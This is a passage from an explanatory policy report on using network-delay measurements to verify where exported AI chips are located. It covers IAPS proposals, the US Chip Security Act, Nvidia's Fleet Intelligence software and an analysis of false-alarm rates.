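7. The system repeats the check over hours or days, and flags the chip only if the results are consistently suspicious.

Before anyone opens a formal investigation, the operator can trace the route the messages took, compare it with databases of internet addresses and ask the internet provider how its network is laid out. These checks should prevent some false accusations, for example when a provider has rerouted its traffic through another country.

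The extra checks are less useful against an owner with an unusually fast connection. The 2024 report warns about *dark fibre*, spare cable that a company can lease and run itself. Data sent over it avoids the congestion and detours of ordinary internet traffic. The follow-up says that using dark fibre takes money and expertise, and that the extra checks might expose it. But it presents those checks mainly as a way to confirm suspicious results, and a chip that seems close enough because of a fast private line won't look suspicious. Repeating the measurement won't help either, because the line stays just as fast. The operator would have to run the extra checks on some of the chips that pass, perhaps chosen at random.

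The scheme must also withstand attacks on the landmarks. IAPS suggests running each landmark's software in a protected area of its processor, which can prove to others that nobody has altered the program. An attacker could still flood the landmarks with traffic to stop them from measuring anything. IAPS expects most such attacks to last only hours, so a later check would usually succeed.

### How the designs differ

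The table compares the two IAPS designs.

| Design choice | IAPS report, 2024 | IAPS follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Who provides the landmarks | Typically cloud or telecoms companies | Cloud companies that rent out servers, with possible help from network security firms |
| Who starts a check | The chip, in the simplest description, though the landmark could do so | The chip |
| How often | Repeatedly, to notice changes in a chip's usual response time | Repeatedly over hours or days, with no fixed schedule |
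| Which chips | Those at high risk of diversion first | High-performance chips in participating countries |
| What a failed check triggers | An inquiry, and possibly limits on the chip in future | More measurements, then an inquiry, and possibly limits in future |
| Chip registry | Recommended | Useful but optional |

Avellar and Grunewald propose that chip makers set up the landmarks. This is convenient because the chip maker already issues the certificates and writes the firmware, but it would then be checking its own customers. Its liability for a later diversion depends on what it knew about the buyer's plans, and the company might learn of those plans from a failed check. Some companies would therefore investigate more carefully, while others might avoid looking closely. Giving the regulator the original measurements, rather than just a list of chips that passed, would make a bad result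 harder to overlook.

Rented servers create a different conflict of interest. The operator should not rent a landmark from the cloud company whose chips it is checking, because a location check relies on the landmark's position and clock, and that company would control both the landmark and the chips.

Who starts the check matters less, as long as the landmark sends the challenge and times the reply on its own clock. If the chip makes the first contact, the owner's firewall normally has to allow only an outgoing connection. The follow-up loses this advantage in step 5, when the other landmarks contact the chip. The first landmark could instead send the chip a list of addresses, and the chip could connect to each one.

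However, a diverted chip may never make that first contact. The operator would notice only by checking a *chip registry*, a central record of who bought each chip and where it was installed. Brass and Aarne expect that combining a registry with location checks would make large-scale deception impractical for most non-government smugglers.

The follow-up describes the registry as optional, but also proposes that owners report when they resell or retire a chip. Somebody would have to keep those reports and match them to individual chips, so the scheme seems to need at least a basic registry. The chip maker could start one from the certificates it has issued, which already identify every chip. The hard part would be finding out who owns each chip now, because the trade involves so many resellers.

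Neither IAPS design sets a fixed interval between checks. The interval determines how long a diverted chip could run before the next check was due. Monthly checks might show that a batch of chips had disappeared, but the owner could use the chips for up to a month before then. The measurements need so few resources that daily checks are realistic.

### Reporting a location or limiting the chip

In a system that only reports locations, a failed check leads to an inquiry, and the chip keeps working. Some proposals would also make the chip slow down or stop after a failed check.

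Brass and Aarne discuss two ways to restrict a chip if nobody can verify its location. *Region locking* would disable the chip completely, much as some printers reject ink cartridges sold in another part of the world. A milder version would slow the chip's connections to other chips until the owner explained the result. Training a large AI model requires many chips to exchange data quickly, so slower connections would interfere with training more than with small jobs on a single chip.

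In the follow-up, IAPS says that throttling or deactivating chips would give owners a strong reason to comply. But IAPS would allow these measures only after thorough tests of the location system's accuracy and security, and thinks they may require tamper-resistant hardware in future chips.

In a reporting system, the owner of a diverted chip can disconnect it from the internet and keep using it. A limit that required the chip to pass a check every week to keep running would restrict this offline use to a week at most. To tell when the week is over, the chip would need either a trusted clock, which the timing check itself does not require, or a counter of the work done since the last check. The owner must not be able to reset whichever one is used.

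Brass and Aarne compare location checks with the registers that phone networks use against theft. Every mobile phone has an identification number, and a network can refuse to connect a phone whose number is on the stolen list, which removes much of the phone's value. An AI chip can train a model without an outside network, so listing its number would do little unless the chip also enforced the restriction.

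Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and former particle physicist, told Reuters that he originally planned a bill to track chips and prevent them from starting up without the proper export licence. The Chip Security Act, which he went on to co-sponsor, covers only tracking. If it passes, the authorities could locate a diverted chip but not switch it off, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Foster intends to propose another bill next year that would make each advanced GPU verify its operating licence before it could connect.

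### The wording of the Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require a way to detect diverted chips but would not prescribe the method. An early text on the website of the House Select Committee on China defines a "chip security mechanism" as any software, firmware, hardware or physical security mechanism. Another draft, published by the House Rules Committee, lists examples, including on-site audits, certifications by US companies that keep control of their chips, and "ping-based location verification". A June 2026 amendment (House Rules Committee, 2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to require a mechanism that allows "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted" to a destination of concern.

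Delay measurement works best for this narrower anti-smuggling question. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, described a more ambitious goal, saying that every exported chip should be "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". Timing alone could not always identify the country, since it cannot distinguish a chip in Singapore from one in the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru.

A House committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports, quoting unnamed sources, that the last congressional leader whose consent was needed agreed on 3 December to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, though it has passed one every year for half a century.

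### Industry objections and the replies

US chip companies have made many of their objections through trade associations. In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which includes Nvidia, and other groups wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee about the bill's "burdensome" tracking requirements. According to Transformer, they asked for a full review of technical feasibility and standards before Congress legislated, and warned that the bill might cost too much without achieving its aims. In March 2026, the SIA called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", quoted in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

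"Untested" is a reasonable criticism of the delay method, because the trials of its algorithms timed ordinary computers, not GPUs signing challenges, and IAPS says that the system's accuracy in permitted countries needs empirical validation. "Infeasible" is harder to justify. Foster told Reuters that Nvidia had already built much of the necessary technology into its chips, and independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. The SIA's objection also covers more than the delay method, because the bill would accept other mechanisms if this one failed.

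Critics also said the deadline was too short. The original bill allowed 180 days, while major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years. Petrie replied that the key needed for location checks is already inside Nvidia's processors, and Transformer cites an IAPS estimate that implementation might take as little as six months. The disagreement is partly about what the chip has to do. A firmware update may be enough for reporting, but a chip that throttles itself and resists tampering could well need new hardware.

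Nvidia's main public concern has been the trust of foreign customers. After the Chinese authorities questioned the security of its chips, the company said that they contained no "kill switches" or backdoors and that adding either would be a bad idea. Transformer points out that delay-based verification needs neither. This answers the objection to a reporting system, in which a failed check does nothing to the chip, but not the objection to region locking, because a chip that stops working when it fails a location check has something very like a kill switch. Customers who read the IAPS proposals could reasonably worry that a reporting system would lead to region locking.

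Brass and Aarne say that their mechanisms would not permit "invasive, unilateral monitoring" and would only let owners prove roughly where their chips are. This describes the measurement fairly, but once an export licence depends on the proof, an owner has little freedom to refuse to provide it.

A related worry is that foreign buyers will turn to competitors such as Huawei. When Transformer reported this argument, Huawei was far behind US companies in quality and scale. Supporters of verification also argue that it could increase exports. IAPS says verification might reduce the need to ban or license sales to whole countries, and the early text of the Chip Security Act mentions larger and faster shipments to more foreign partners. Verification alone would not guarantee this, because the US government would also have to relax its rules.

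Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer that the method makes sense only while the US government wants to restrict China's access to chips, and that this might not last. The government had by then relaxed its controls on some Nvidia chips. But in November 2026 it restricted remote access, so it still wants to limit China's use of the most capable chips.

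### What Nvidia told Congress in late 2026

On 12 November 2026, Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately accepted that the company could carry out the bill's tracking measures. He described their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Newsroom America reports that Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation, so the claim rests on Foster's memory. It concerns the bill's measures in general, and he does not seem to have said whether the representatives had timing measurements in mind.

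Nvidia changed its public position on 30 November. It announced that it would require some foreign cloud providers to use its Fleet Intelligence software and said the software could verify their chips' locations for Commerce Department audits, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

Three days later, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee. In 2025 he had said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Now he acknowledged that computers containing Nvidia chips had been smuggled into China, and blamed a supply chain too complicated to track, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He said the chips had got there through "our customers' customers' customer".

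Huang told the senators in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that Nvidia had developed and deployed Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling", but that no company could stop smuggling alone. He did not say whether Nvidia could locate a chip whose owner refused to cooperate.

Huang's description of the supply chain is plausible but a weak argument against location checks. A sales record becomes less useful each time somebody resells the chip, but a signed reply still identifies the chip as long as the current owner connects it and lets it respond.

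## Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence and other working implementations

Fleet Intelligence, the software that Huang described to the senators, began as an optional tool for keeping data centres running smoothly. Nvidia now presents it as a way to verify where chips are. The software's technical documents explain in some detail how it monitors a GPU and confirms the GPU's identity, but contain very little about how it determines the GPU's location.

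### From an optional tool to a requirement

In December 2025, news outlets reported that Nvidia had built location-verification software and had been demonstrating it privately for several months. According to TRT World, an Nvidia official said the software would estimate a chip's location from the communication delay between the chip and servers that Nvidia runs. Customers could choose whether to install it. Nvidia planned to start with Blackwell chips and was looking for ways to support the older Hopper and Ampere generations. China's cybersecurity regulator had asked the company whether such features could serve as backdoors, which Nvidia denied.

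In its own post about the software that month, Nvidia described an "opt-in, customer-installed service" that would help data centres track power use, find overheating equipment and identify failing parts. The post did not mention smuggling, export controls or delay measurements. It mentioned location only when describing "compute zones", groups of machines enrolled at the same physical or cloud location.

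Nvidia also wrote that its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. This is compatible with what the official had said, because estimating a location from network delay requires no tracking hardware. Tom's Hardware pointed out that making the software optional might limit its use against smugglers.

Nvidia made the software generally available for free in May 2026. Two cloud companies, Lambda and IREN, had tried it earlier. Nvidia reviews each customer's application before giving access, according to its *Signing Up for Fleet Intelligence*. The launch post again presented the software as a tool for managing large numbers of GPUs.

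The stated purpose of Fleet Intelligence changed on 30 November 2026, when Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to use it. The aim was "to help combat the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nvidia also said it would continue to check customers' sites after delivery.

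The announcement left several practical questions open. CBS News reported that the requirement would apply to "some" overseas providers, while Martin's account mentions no exceptions. Nvidia gave no start date and did not explain how it would verify locations during BIS audits, according to TecnoAndroid (2026), an Italian technology site. Nvidia had also not disclosed any penalties for noncompliance, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*.

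Customers may have a stronger reason to install the software if it helps them get export licences. Martin reports that the BIS rules issued in November require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Nvidia partner with a regional hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped its customers get approved. He also complained that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance.

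In the first three days of December, Huang and Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, answered questions from Congress. After Teter's closed session, Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told reporters that Nvidia's controls were probably like those of "a video game chip making company", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026).

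Senators also asked Huang about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). US authorities are investigating Megaspeed for smuggling chips to China. Huang said he had not believed the company was diverting chips and that he wanted a thorough investigation, according to TRT Haber's *Nvidia CEO'su Huang, "karmaşık ve geniş" tedarik zincirinin, çip kaçakçılığına zemin hazırladığını*.

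Fleet Intelligence could give Nvidia better evidence than a customer's assurances in a case like this. If a customer kept the software running on all its servers, Nvidia would have a regular record of which chips were still in contact. Whether it would also show that the chips were in the right country depends on where the software gets its location information.

### How the software works

Fleet Intelligence has three main parts: a program, called an agent, that runs on each of the customer's servers; a cloud service that collects the agents' reports; and an attestation service that checks the GPUs' signatures. Nvidia runs both services.

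Nvidia built the agent on gpud, an open-source program for monitoring GPUs. The agent's code is also public, so customers can inspect what it collects. Its readme (Nvidia, 2026) lists measurements such as the GPU's power use, temperature, clock speed and errors, along with the server's processor, memory, disk and network use. The agent only reads this information and does not change the server's settings.

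Connecting a server to the service works like this, according to Nvidia's *Usage* page for the agent:

1. The operator gives the agent an access token from Nvidia.
2. The agent checks that the server has a suitable GPU and the necessary software.
3. It sends the token to Nvidia over an encrypted connection and receives a second token in return.
4. It stores the second token, together with the internet addresses for sending measurements and logs and for obtaining a *nonce*, a random number for one-time use.
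5. From then on, it uses these details to send its reports automatically.

The server should appear on the operator's dashboard within about five minutes, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*.

The nonce probably serves as the challenge when a GPU proves its identity. Nvidia explains in its launch post that the agent obtains measurements from the GPU, signed using certificates on the device, and sends them to the attestation service. That service compares them with a Reference Integrity Manifest, a file of approved values that Nvidia produces with each version of the GPU's basic firmware, and reports a pass or a fail. According to its *Architecture Overview*, Nvidia also checks whether it has revoked the certificate behind the manifest. The check runs once a day, or whenever the operator requests it.

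An operator could modify the open-source agent to report invented temperatures and serial numbers, but a signed attestation is much harder to fake.

However, Fleet Intelligence monitors more kinds of GPU than it can attest. The launch post lists three generations, and Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes show that version 1.4 added two older ones:

| GPU generation | Examples | Monitored | Attested |
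|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere | A100 | Yes, since version 1.4 | No |
| Ada Lovelace | L40, L40S | Yes, since version 1.4 | No |
| Hopper | H100, H200 | Yes | No |
| Blackwell | B200, GB200 | Yes | Yes |
| Vera Rubin | | Yes | Yes |

Hopper chips can be attested, and Schambach and colleagues attested an H200 in the tests described earlier, but Fleet Intelligence does not use that ability. An auditor who relies on Fleet Intelligence for an H100 or H200 must therefore trust software on the customer's own server.

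Since version 1.5, customers have also been able to request an inventory report as a PDF with Nvidia's digital signature. The signature lets an auditor confirm that the report came from Nvidia and that nobody has edited it. But it does not make the underlying information more reliable, so if the customer supplied a false location, the signed report would contain it.

### Where the location comes from

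The best-documented form of location in Fleet Intelligence is a label that the operator enters. Version 1.1 of the user guide describes compute zones as groups of machines in similar places, such as the same data centre, state or country. New machines started as "Unassigned", and the operator assigned them to zones through the website.

Nvidia changed this in versions 1.4.1 and 1.4.2. Operators can no longer create zones on the website, and the release notes say that the agent assigns machines to zones automatically. The agent seems to do this by passing on the operator's own label, not by working out where it is. According to the *Usage* page, the operator can enter an optional compute zone when enrolling a server, and the agent stores it. The operator can later replace or delete the zone.

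If the operator enrols the server again without entering a zone, the agent keeps the old one. Suppose a company in Malaysia enrols a server containing eight B200s under the zone "Kuala Lumpur", then sells it to a buyer in Shanghai. If the buyer connects the server and doesn't change the agent's settings, the agent will still report "Kuala Lumpur". The GPUs are genuine and nobody has altered their firmware, so they will also pass attestation, and nothing in this part of the system would reveal the move.

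Fleet Intelligence also has separate location fields for machines and for zones, which other programs can read through its interface. In version 1.9, Nvidia shortened "geoLocation" to "location" in the field names. Nvidia does not explain in the release notes where the location data comes from. It could come from the operator, a database that matches internet addresses to places, or delay measurements. A dishonest owner could easily manipulate the first two, for example by using a relay in Kuala Lumpur to give a server in Shanghai a Malaysian internet address.

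The evidence that Nvidia measures delay comes from news reports. The table compares them with Nvidia's two posts, the user guide, the *Usage* page and the release notes up to version 1.9:

| Question | Nvidia's documents | News reports |
|---|---|---|
| Does Nvidia measure delay? | Not mentioned | Yes, according to an Nvidia official in December 2025 |
| Which servers take part? | Not mentioned | Servers that Nvidia runs, with no number or locations given |
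| Who determines the location? | The operator enters the zone, and the source of the location fields is unclear | The software estimates it |
| How precise is the result? | No figure | It shows the country, according to Wccftech |

A year after the first reports, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) again described the software as using communications latency. This is weak confirmation, because the article may be repeating the earlier reports.

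The official's statement is still good evidence that Nvidia built a delay-based system, but weaker evidence that the version customers now install uses one. The public list of the agent's components includes attestation, enrolment and data export, but nothing specifically for measuring delay. The current version could use delay anyway, because Nvidia's servers could time their connections with the agent without special code on the customer's side.

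### What Nvidia's servers could measure

Every time an agent contacts the cloud service, they exchange several messages to set up the encrypted connection. A server at a known location could time one of these exchanges and calculate the maximum distance to the customer's machine. This could work well in Singapore or Kuala Lumpur, where a server could set its round-trip limit above 18 ms and still rule out China, assuming signals travel at fibre speed.

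Such a measurement would apply to the host, since the agent runs there and handles the connection. The *Usage* page advises operators whose servers are behind a firewall to check their settings for a proxy, a separate computer that relays traffic. If Nvidia timed only the first step of opening a connection through a proxy, it could measure the distance to the proxy instead of the host.

Timing the attestation would involve the GPU itself, but if the attestation takes more than a second, as it did on the H200, the measured time would be useless for limiting how far away the GPU could be.

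Nvidia's documents also give no time limit for answering the daily challenge. If there is none, a host in Kuala Lumpur could answer Nvidia's network messages quickly and forward the challenge to a GPU in Shanghai.

None of the documents in the table gives an error rate for location, for either honest or dishonest customers. Nvidia is in a good position to produce one. It operates hundreds of thousands of GPUs through its DGX Cloud service and presumably knows where they are. It could estimate their locations with Fleet Intelligence and report how often the software got the country wrong. This would show how many honest customers would have trouble passing, though not how well the system resists cheating.

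### Coverage and disconnected chips

In its November statement, Nvidia said that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is a large deployment for software that had been generally available for about six months, but DGX Cloud alone has hundreds of thousands of GPUs, so the software reaches only a minority of the chips Nvidia has made. The number covered is also close to the Center for a New American Security's rough estimate of how many chips were smuggled into China in 2024.

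The number covered is also a poor guide to how much smuggling the software could detect. Until November, every customer that used it had chosen to, and a company planning to resell its chips to China had no reason to volunteer. The new requirement should bring in some less willing customers. As announced, though, it covers neoclouds, while the usual smuggling route starts with a distributor or a shell company that may never run a data centre. To cover that route, Nvidia would have to extend the requirement to other buyers or refuse to supply resellers that could not show where the chips had gone.

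A customer can stop a server from reporting with a single command, which deletes the agent's tokens and Nvidia's addresses. Nvidia suggests using the command when retiring a machine, moving to another service or fixing a login problem, so its use is not in itself suspicious. The agent can also collect data without a network connection and save it to a file, which an auditor could read but not use to time a reply.

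Fleet Intelligence keeps some record of chips that stop reporting. It shows when each machine last made contact, and since version 1.8 the dashboard has charted the share of machines online over the previous ten days. Customers can have the service automatically remove machines after a long absence, but it keeps a list of those removals and still includes the machines in inventory reports.

This could be one of the software's most useful features for export controls. If 500 GPUs in Malaysia disappeared on the same weekend, Nvidia could ask the customer about them within days instead of waiting for the next site visit. Nvidia has not said publicly whether it watches for such patterns. The customer can choose how long Fleet Intelligence keeps its data, and the default in version 1.1 is 365 days. For an audit, Nvidia or BIS would need a separate copy that the customer could not delete.

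The software agent cannot slow or disable a GPU, even one that disappears, which is consistent with Nvidia's promise not to build a kill switch. Nvidia's main leverage over a customer that refuses to cooperate is probably its control over future sales and support.

### Other implementations

Google has reportedly tracked its chips for longer. In May 2025, two people with direct knowledge of its operations told Reuters that it already tracked the location of its in-house AI chips and others in its data centres for security purposes.

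This shows that a large company considers such tracking worthwhile, but Google has an easier task than an export regulator. It controls the buildings, networks and host servers, so it can combine its inventory records with signals from the machines. It mainly has to detect theft or mistakes, whereas a regulator has to allow for a dishonest owner.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* is still the clearest public demonstration of delay measurement on AI hardware. The researchers timed rented GPUs from outside, without special access to the cloud provider's systems.

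That system put a physical limit on where the machine could be, but did not prove that a particular GPU had answered in time. Nvidia can use Fleet Intelligence to confirm a Blackwell GPU's identity every day, but has not published a measurement that limits the GPU's distance from any known location. A regulator could use the two together, with independent landmarks timing the host while Nvidia attests the GPU. This would catch an owner who moved a whole server to Shanghai and kept it connected, but not one who moved only the GPU and forwarded its attestation.

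## False alarms and failed checks

A false alarm occurs when a data centre that obeys every rule still fails a location check because its replies arrive late, carry a signature the landmark cannot accept, or never arrive.

Nobody seems to have published a false-alarm rate for AI chips. The closest thing is a remark by Brass and Aarne in IAPS's 2024 report. After looking at real ping times, they concluded that limits based on the speed of light in a vacuum would often fail to clear chips fairly close to a landmark, "perhaps even in more than 50% of cases". They say they did a moderate amount of experimentation but give no cities, distances or number of measurements, so the figure is only an impression.

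When an honest chip fails to prove that it is in a permitted place, the result is a "false negative" if the test is defined as looking for that proof. A regulator looking for smuggled chips would call the same result a "false positive", as *AI Compute Governance: Verifying AI Chip Location* does. "False alarm" means the same thing in both cases.

Newer measurements are scattered. The online article uses Microsoft's figures for its cloud regions in Seoul and Busan, South Korea. The median round trip between them was 10 ms over the 30 days to 19 June 2024, which gives a distance limit of 1,000 km at fibre speed or 1,500 km at vacuum speed. The article estimates that China is 385 km from Seoul at its nearest, so a landmark in Seoul needs a reply within 3.85 ms to rule China out at fibre speed. An honest chip in Busan would normally fail. Distance is a large part of the problem here, because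 light would need about 3.3 ms for the round trip even in a perfectly straight fibre, though the article attributes false alarms mainly to congestion.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* tested three rented machines, all apparently where their providers claimed. The radii of their smallest discs ranged from 79 km to 3,168 km. The largest disc, for a machine in Bulgaria, would probably not rule out Russia, and only 30 of 48 landmarks produced a usable time in that test. Three machines are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that results can vary widely even when the claimed location is true.

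### What each kind of failure looks like

| Cause | What appears in the data | How to tell it from a move |
|---|---|---|
| Detoured route | Replies are late by a similar amount at all hours | A route trace shows the detour, and other machines at the site have the same delay |
| Congestion | Delays vary and rise at busy times | The fastest replies return to normal at quiet times |
| New network provider | The delay jumps once and stays there | The whole site changes at the same moment, usually with new internet addresses |
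| Wrong landmark position or clock | Chips at many sites fail with one landmark | The same chips pass with other landmarks |
| Landmark outage | Chips with unrelated owners stop answering one landmark | Other landmarks still get replies |
| Firewall | Challenges go unanswered, but the site's other traffic continues | Replies start when the operator changes the firewall settings |
| Isolated data centre | No chip at the site has ever answered | Timing cannot help, so somebody has to inspect the site |
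| Software fault | Servers go silent after an update, or send reports without valid signatures | The host still answers pings, and its logs show the fault |
| Chip off or under repair | One chip or server goes silent | It answers again later, or the operator produces a repair record |
| Chip resold | The chip goes silent and may reappear at a new address | The new owner confirms the sale, and the chip passes at its new site |

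Switching network providers can change a chip's delay much as moving the chip would. Frequent checks help distinguish the two because a chip cannot sign challenges while it is being shipped. If a chip in Kuala Lumpur answers every hour and its delay jumps from 3 ms to 21 ms between two checks, nobody has had time to ship it to China and install it there. Unless somebody has copied its key, the route must have changed. With monthly checks, either a new route or a move could explain the same jump.

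The verifier can also time another machine at the same site. *GeoFINDR* (2025), a system for checking where cloud machines are, assumes that two similar machines on the same network have the same round-trip time to a third. If the delays to the chip and its neighbour both rise from 6 ms to 30 ms, the route is the likely cause. If only the chip's delay rises, the chip deserves a closer look. This works only if the verifier has independent evidence of where the neighbour is, because an owner could move both machines.

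*AI Compute Governance* proposes comparing an ordinary ping to the host with a signed reply from the chip. Congestion should slow both, so subtracting the ping time from the reply time leaves the signing time. For example, if the ping takes 25 ms, the signed reply takes 27 ms and this chip model normally signs in 2 ms, the chip is probably close to the host. If the host had forwarded the challenge to a chip 2,000 km away, the signed reply would take at least 20 ms longer at fibre speed.

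This comparison cannot detect when a whole server has moved, because both times would rise together. A dishonest host could also delay its pings to hide the difference, though the article suggests timing other machines nearby to expose this. The comparison also needs a steady signing time. The article assumes that signing takes either less than 1 ms or a constant time, but Schambach and colleagues found that the time for full H200 attestations varied by tens of milliseconds.

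### When a chip does not answer

Nvidia's documents for Fleet Intelligence describe several ordinary faults that can stop a chip from responding. In its *Troubleshooting* guide, Nvidia expects most problems to arise in the agent on the customer's servers. The guide tells operators to check that the agent is running, that the server can detect its GPUs and that the driver has loaded. It also warns that a firewall may block pings to Nvidia, so a failed ping does not prove that the connection is down.

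According to Nvidia's *RPM Installation* page, the agent also needs a recent version of Nvidia's GPU management software and a separate attestation package. A server that misses an update could therefore fail a check even if nobody has touched the chip.

Chips also break. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 GPUs at a US supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 would lose about 450 chips a year, or nearly nine a week. Each would permanently stop responding and be replaced by a new chip with a different key. A registry that did not record replacements would soon list hundreds of chips as missing that had only broken down.

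Some operators isolate sensitive systems from the internet, so their chips can never answer a landmark. If silence counted as a violation, these sites would always fail, but exempting them would let a smuggler claim that a missing cluster was isolated too. The exemption would have to depend on some other check, such as a site visit.

Faults at the landmarks can affect many owners at once. Transformer reports that a demonstration of location verification on Nvidia H100s used servers from Google Cloud Run. Renting every landmark from one provider is convenient, but a failure at that provider could make every chip appear to stop responding. IAPS's follow-up proposal recommends giving each chip several landmark addresses, which would work best if the landmarks were hosted by different providers.

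A wrongly recorded landmark position can also cause false alarms, for example by making the landmark's circle seem to cross a border. *Rooting Out Incorrect RIPE Atlas Probe Geolocations* (2024) looks for such errors by timing messages between RIPE Atlas probes and the root servers of the internet's naming system. If a reply arrives sooner than light in fibre could cover the recorded distance, at least one of the positions must be wrong. The test cannot find errors that make the two machines seem closer together than they are. A regulator could run the test regularly between its own landmarks.

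Finally, a chip might fail the identity check instead of the distance check. Tee and Happel found that physical fingerprints from the same GPU occasionally differ a lot between runs. A system that relied on one run could therefore reject the correct chip even when it is where it should be.

### How many flags would be right

Imagine a fleet of 100,000 chips, of which smugglers have diverted 1%, or 1,000. The check flags 900 of these (90%) and misses the other 100. The number of false alarms then depends on how often the check flags the 99,000 chips that are where they should be:

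| False-alarm rate | Diverted chips flagged | Permitted chips flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 900 | 99 | 90% |
| 1% | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 5% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 50% | 900 | 49,500 | 2% |

With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about nine in ten flags are correct. With a rate of 5%, only about one in seven is correct, even though the check catches diverted chips just as well. The last row shows what would happen if Brass and Aarne's impression of vacuum-speed limits applied to the whole fleet.

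In general, if *d* is the share of chips diverted, *s* the share of diverted chips that the check flags and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

share of flags that are right = *ds* / (*ds* + (1 − *d*)*f*)

The result depends heavily on *d*, which no regulator knows. If smugglers had diverted only 100 of the 100,000 chips, even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about 100 false alarms alongside 90 correct flags.

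A flag can still be useful when most flags are wrong. In the 5% case, a flag raises the chance of diversion for a particular chip from 1% to 15%, which is enough reason to question the operator but too weak to justify a penalty.

A quoted false-alarm rate also needs a time period. If each daily check had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a compliant chip would have a 31% chance of at least one in a year.

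### Why repeating a check only sometimes helps

Repeating a whole check on another day, like keeping the fastest of several replies, reduces the variable delay from queues and processing but not the fixed delay of the route. *WHEREIS* (2026), a paper on whether internet addresses are in the regions where their owners registered them, also distinguishes between these two kinds of delay.

The effect on the fleet depends on how much of the 5% false-alarm rate comes from congestion and how much from permanently bad routes. The table assumes that the verifier flags a chip only if it fails every check, and that the same 900 diverted chips always fail. In one case, all the false alarms come from congestion that affects each check independently. In the other, 990 honest chips have a permanently bad route, and congestion causes the remaining false alarms.

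| Checks failed in a row | False alarms, congestion only | Flags that are right | False alarms, with 990 bad routes | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,950 | 15% | 4,950 | 15% |
| 2 | 248 | 78% | 1,150 | 44% |
| 3 | 12 | 99% | 996 | 47% |

Three checks almost eliminate false alarms from congestion. But the 990 chips with a bad route fail every time, so more checks would still leave about half the flags wrong.

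Repeating checks helps against congestion only if they are far enough apart. A link that is busy at 8 p.m. will probably still be busy ten minutes later, so three checks that evening may provide little more information than one. IAPS's proposal to compare results over hours or days makes more sense, especially if some checks are done at night.

Using a different landmark does not always provide an independent test. *Disjoint in Name Only* points out that internet paths through separate networks can share the same physical route. Two landmarks in different cities might both reach a data centre through one congested cable.

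### Why false alarms cluster by site

Chips in the same data centre usually share its internet connection, its firewall and often its software. A failure caused by one of these is likely to affect hundreds or thousands of chips at once. The 990 chips with a bad route could all belong to a single data centre.

This makes the regulator's work easier, because one phone call to that data centre might explain all 990 failures, and one new landmark nearby might prevent more. Brass and Aarne suggest that regulators would probably want to monitor groups of chips that share, for example, a buyer or shipping company, instead of individual chips.

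Knowing which servers at a site failed mainly helps to rule out explanations. If one server fails and its 100 neighbours pass, the site's route to the landmark is probably not at fault. If the whole site fails, the cause may be innocent, but smugglers also move chips in bulk, as prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case.

Clustering also makes false-alarm rates harder to measure. A trial on 1,000 chips in one data centre might produce no false alarms or 1,000, depending on a single cable. A trial on ten chips in each of 100 data centres would provide much more information. Nvidia's guide similarly warns people looking for faults that a server that seems representative may not be if the others have a different network, location or data centre.

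### Choosing a threshold

The verifier has to decide how late a reply can be before the chip fails, which means trading false alarms against missed diversions. Here are some invented results for the same fleet, assuming that every landmark is 600 km from the nearest restricted border:

| Slowest reply accepted | Permitted chips that fail | Diverted chips that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 4 ms (vacuum-speed limit) | 19,800 (20%) | 0 |
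| 6 ms (fibre-speed limit) | 4,950 (5%) | 10 (1%) |
| 9 ms (looser than either physical limit) | 990 (1%) | 100 (10%) |

Raising the limit from 4 ms to 6 ms prevents 14,850 false alarms but causes the check to miss ten more diverted chips, so it prevents 1,485 false alarms for each additional missed chip. Raising it again to 9 ms prevents only 44 false alarms for each additional missed chip. A regulator that considered one missed chip as bad as 150 false alarms would therefore choose 6 ms.

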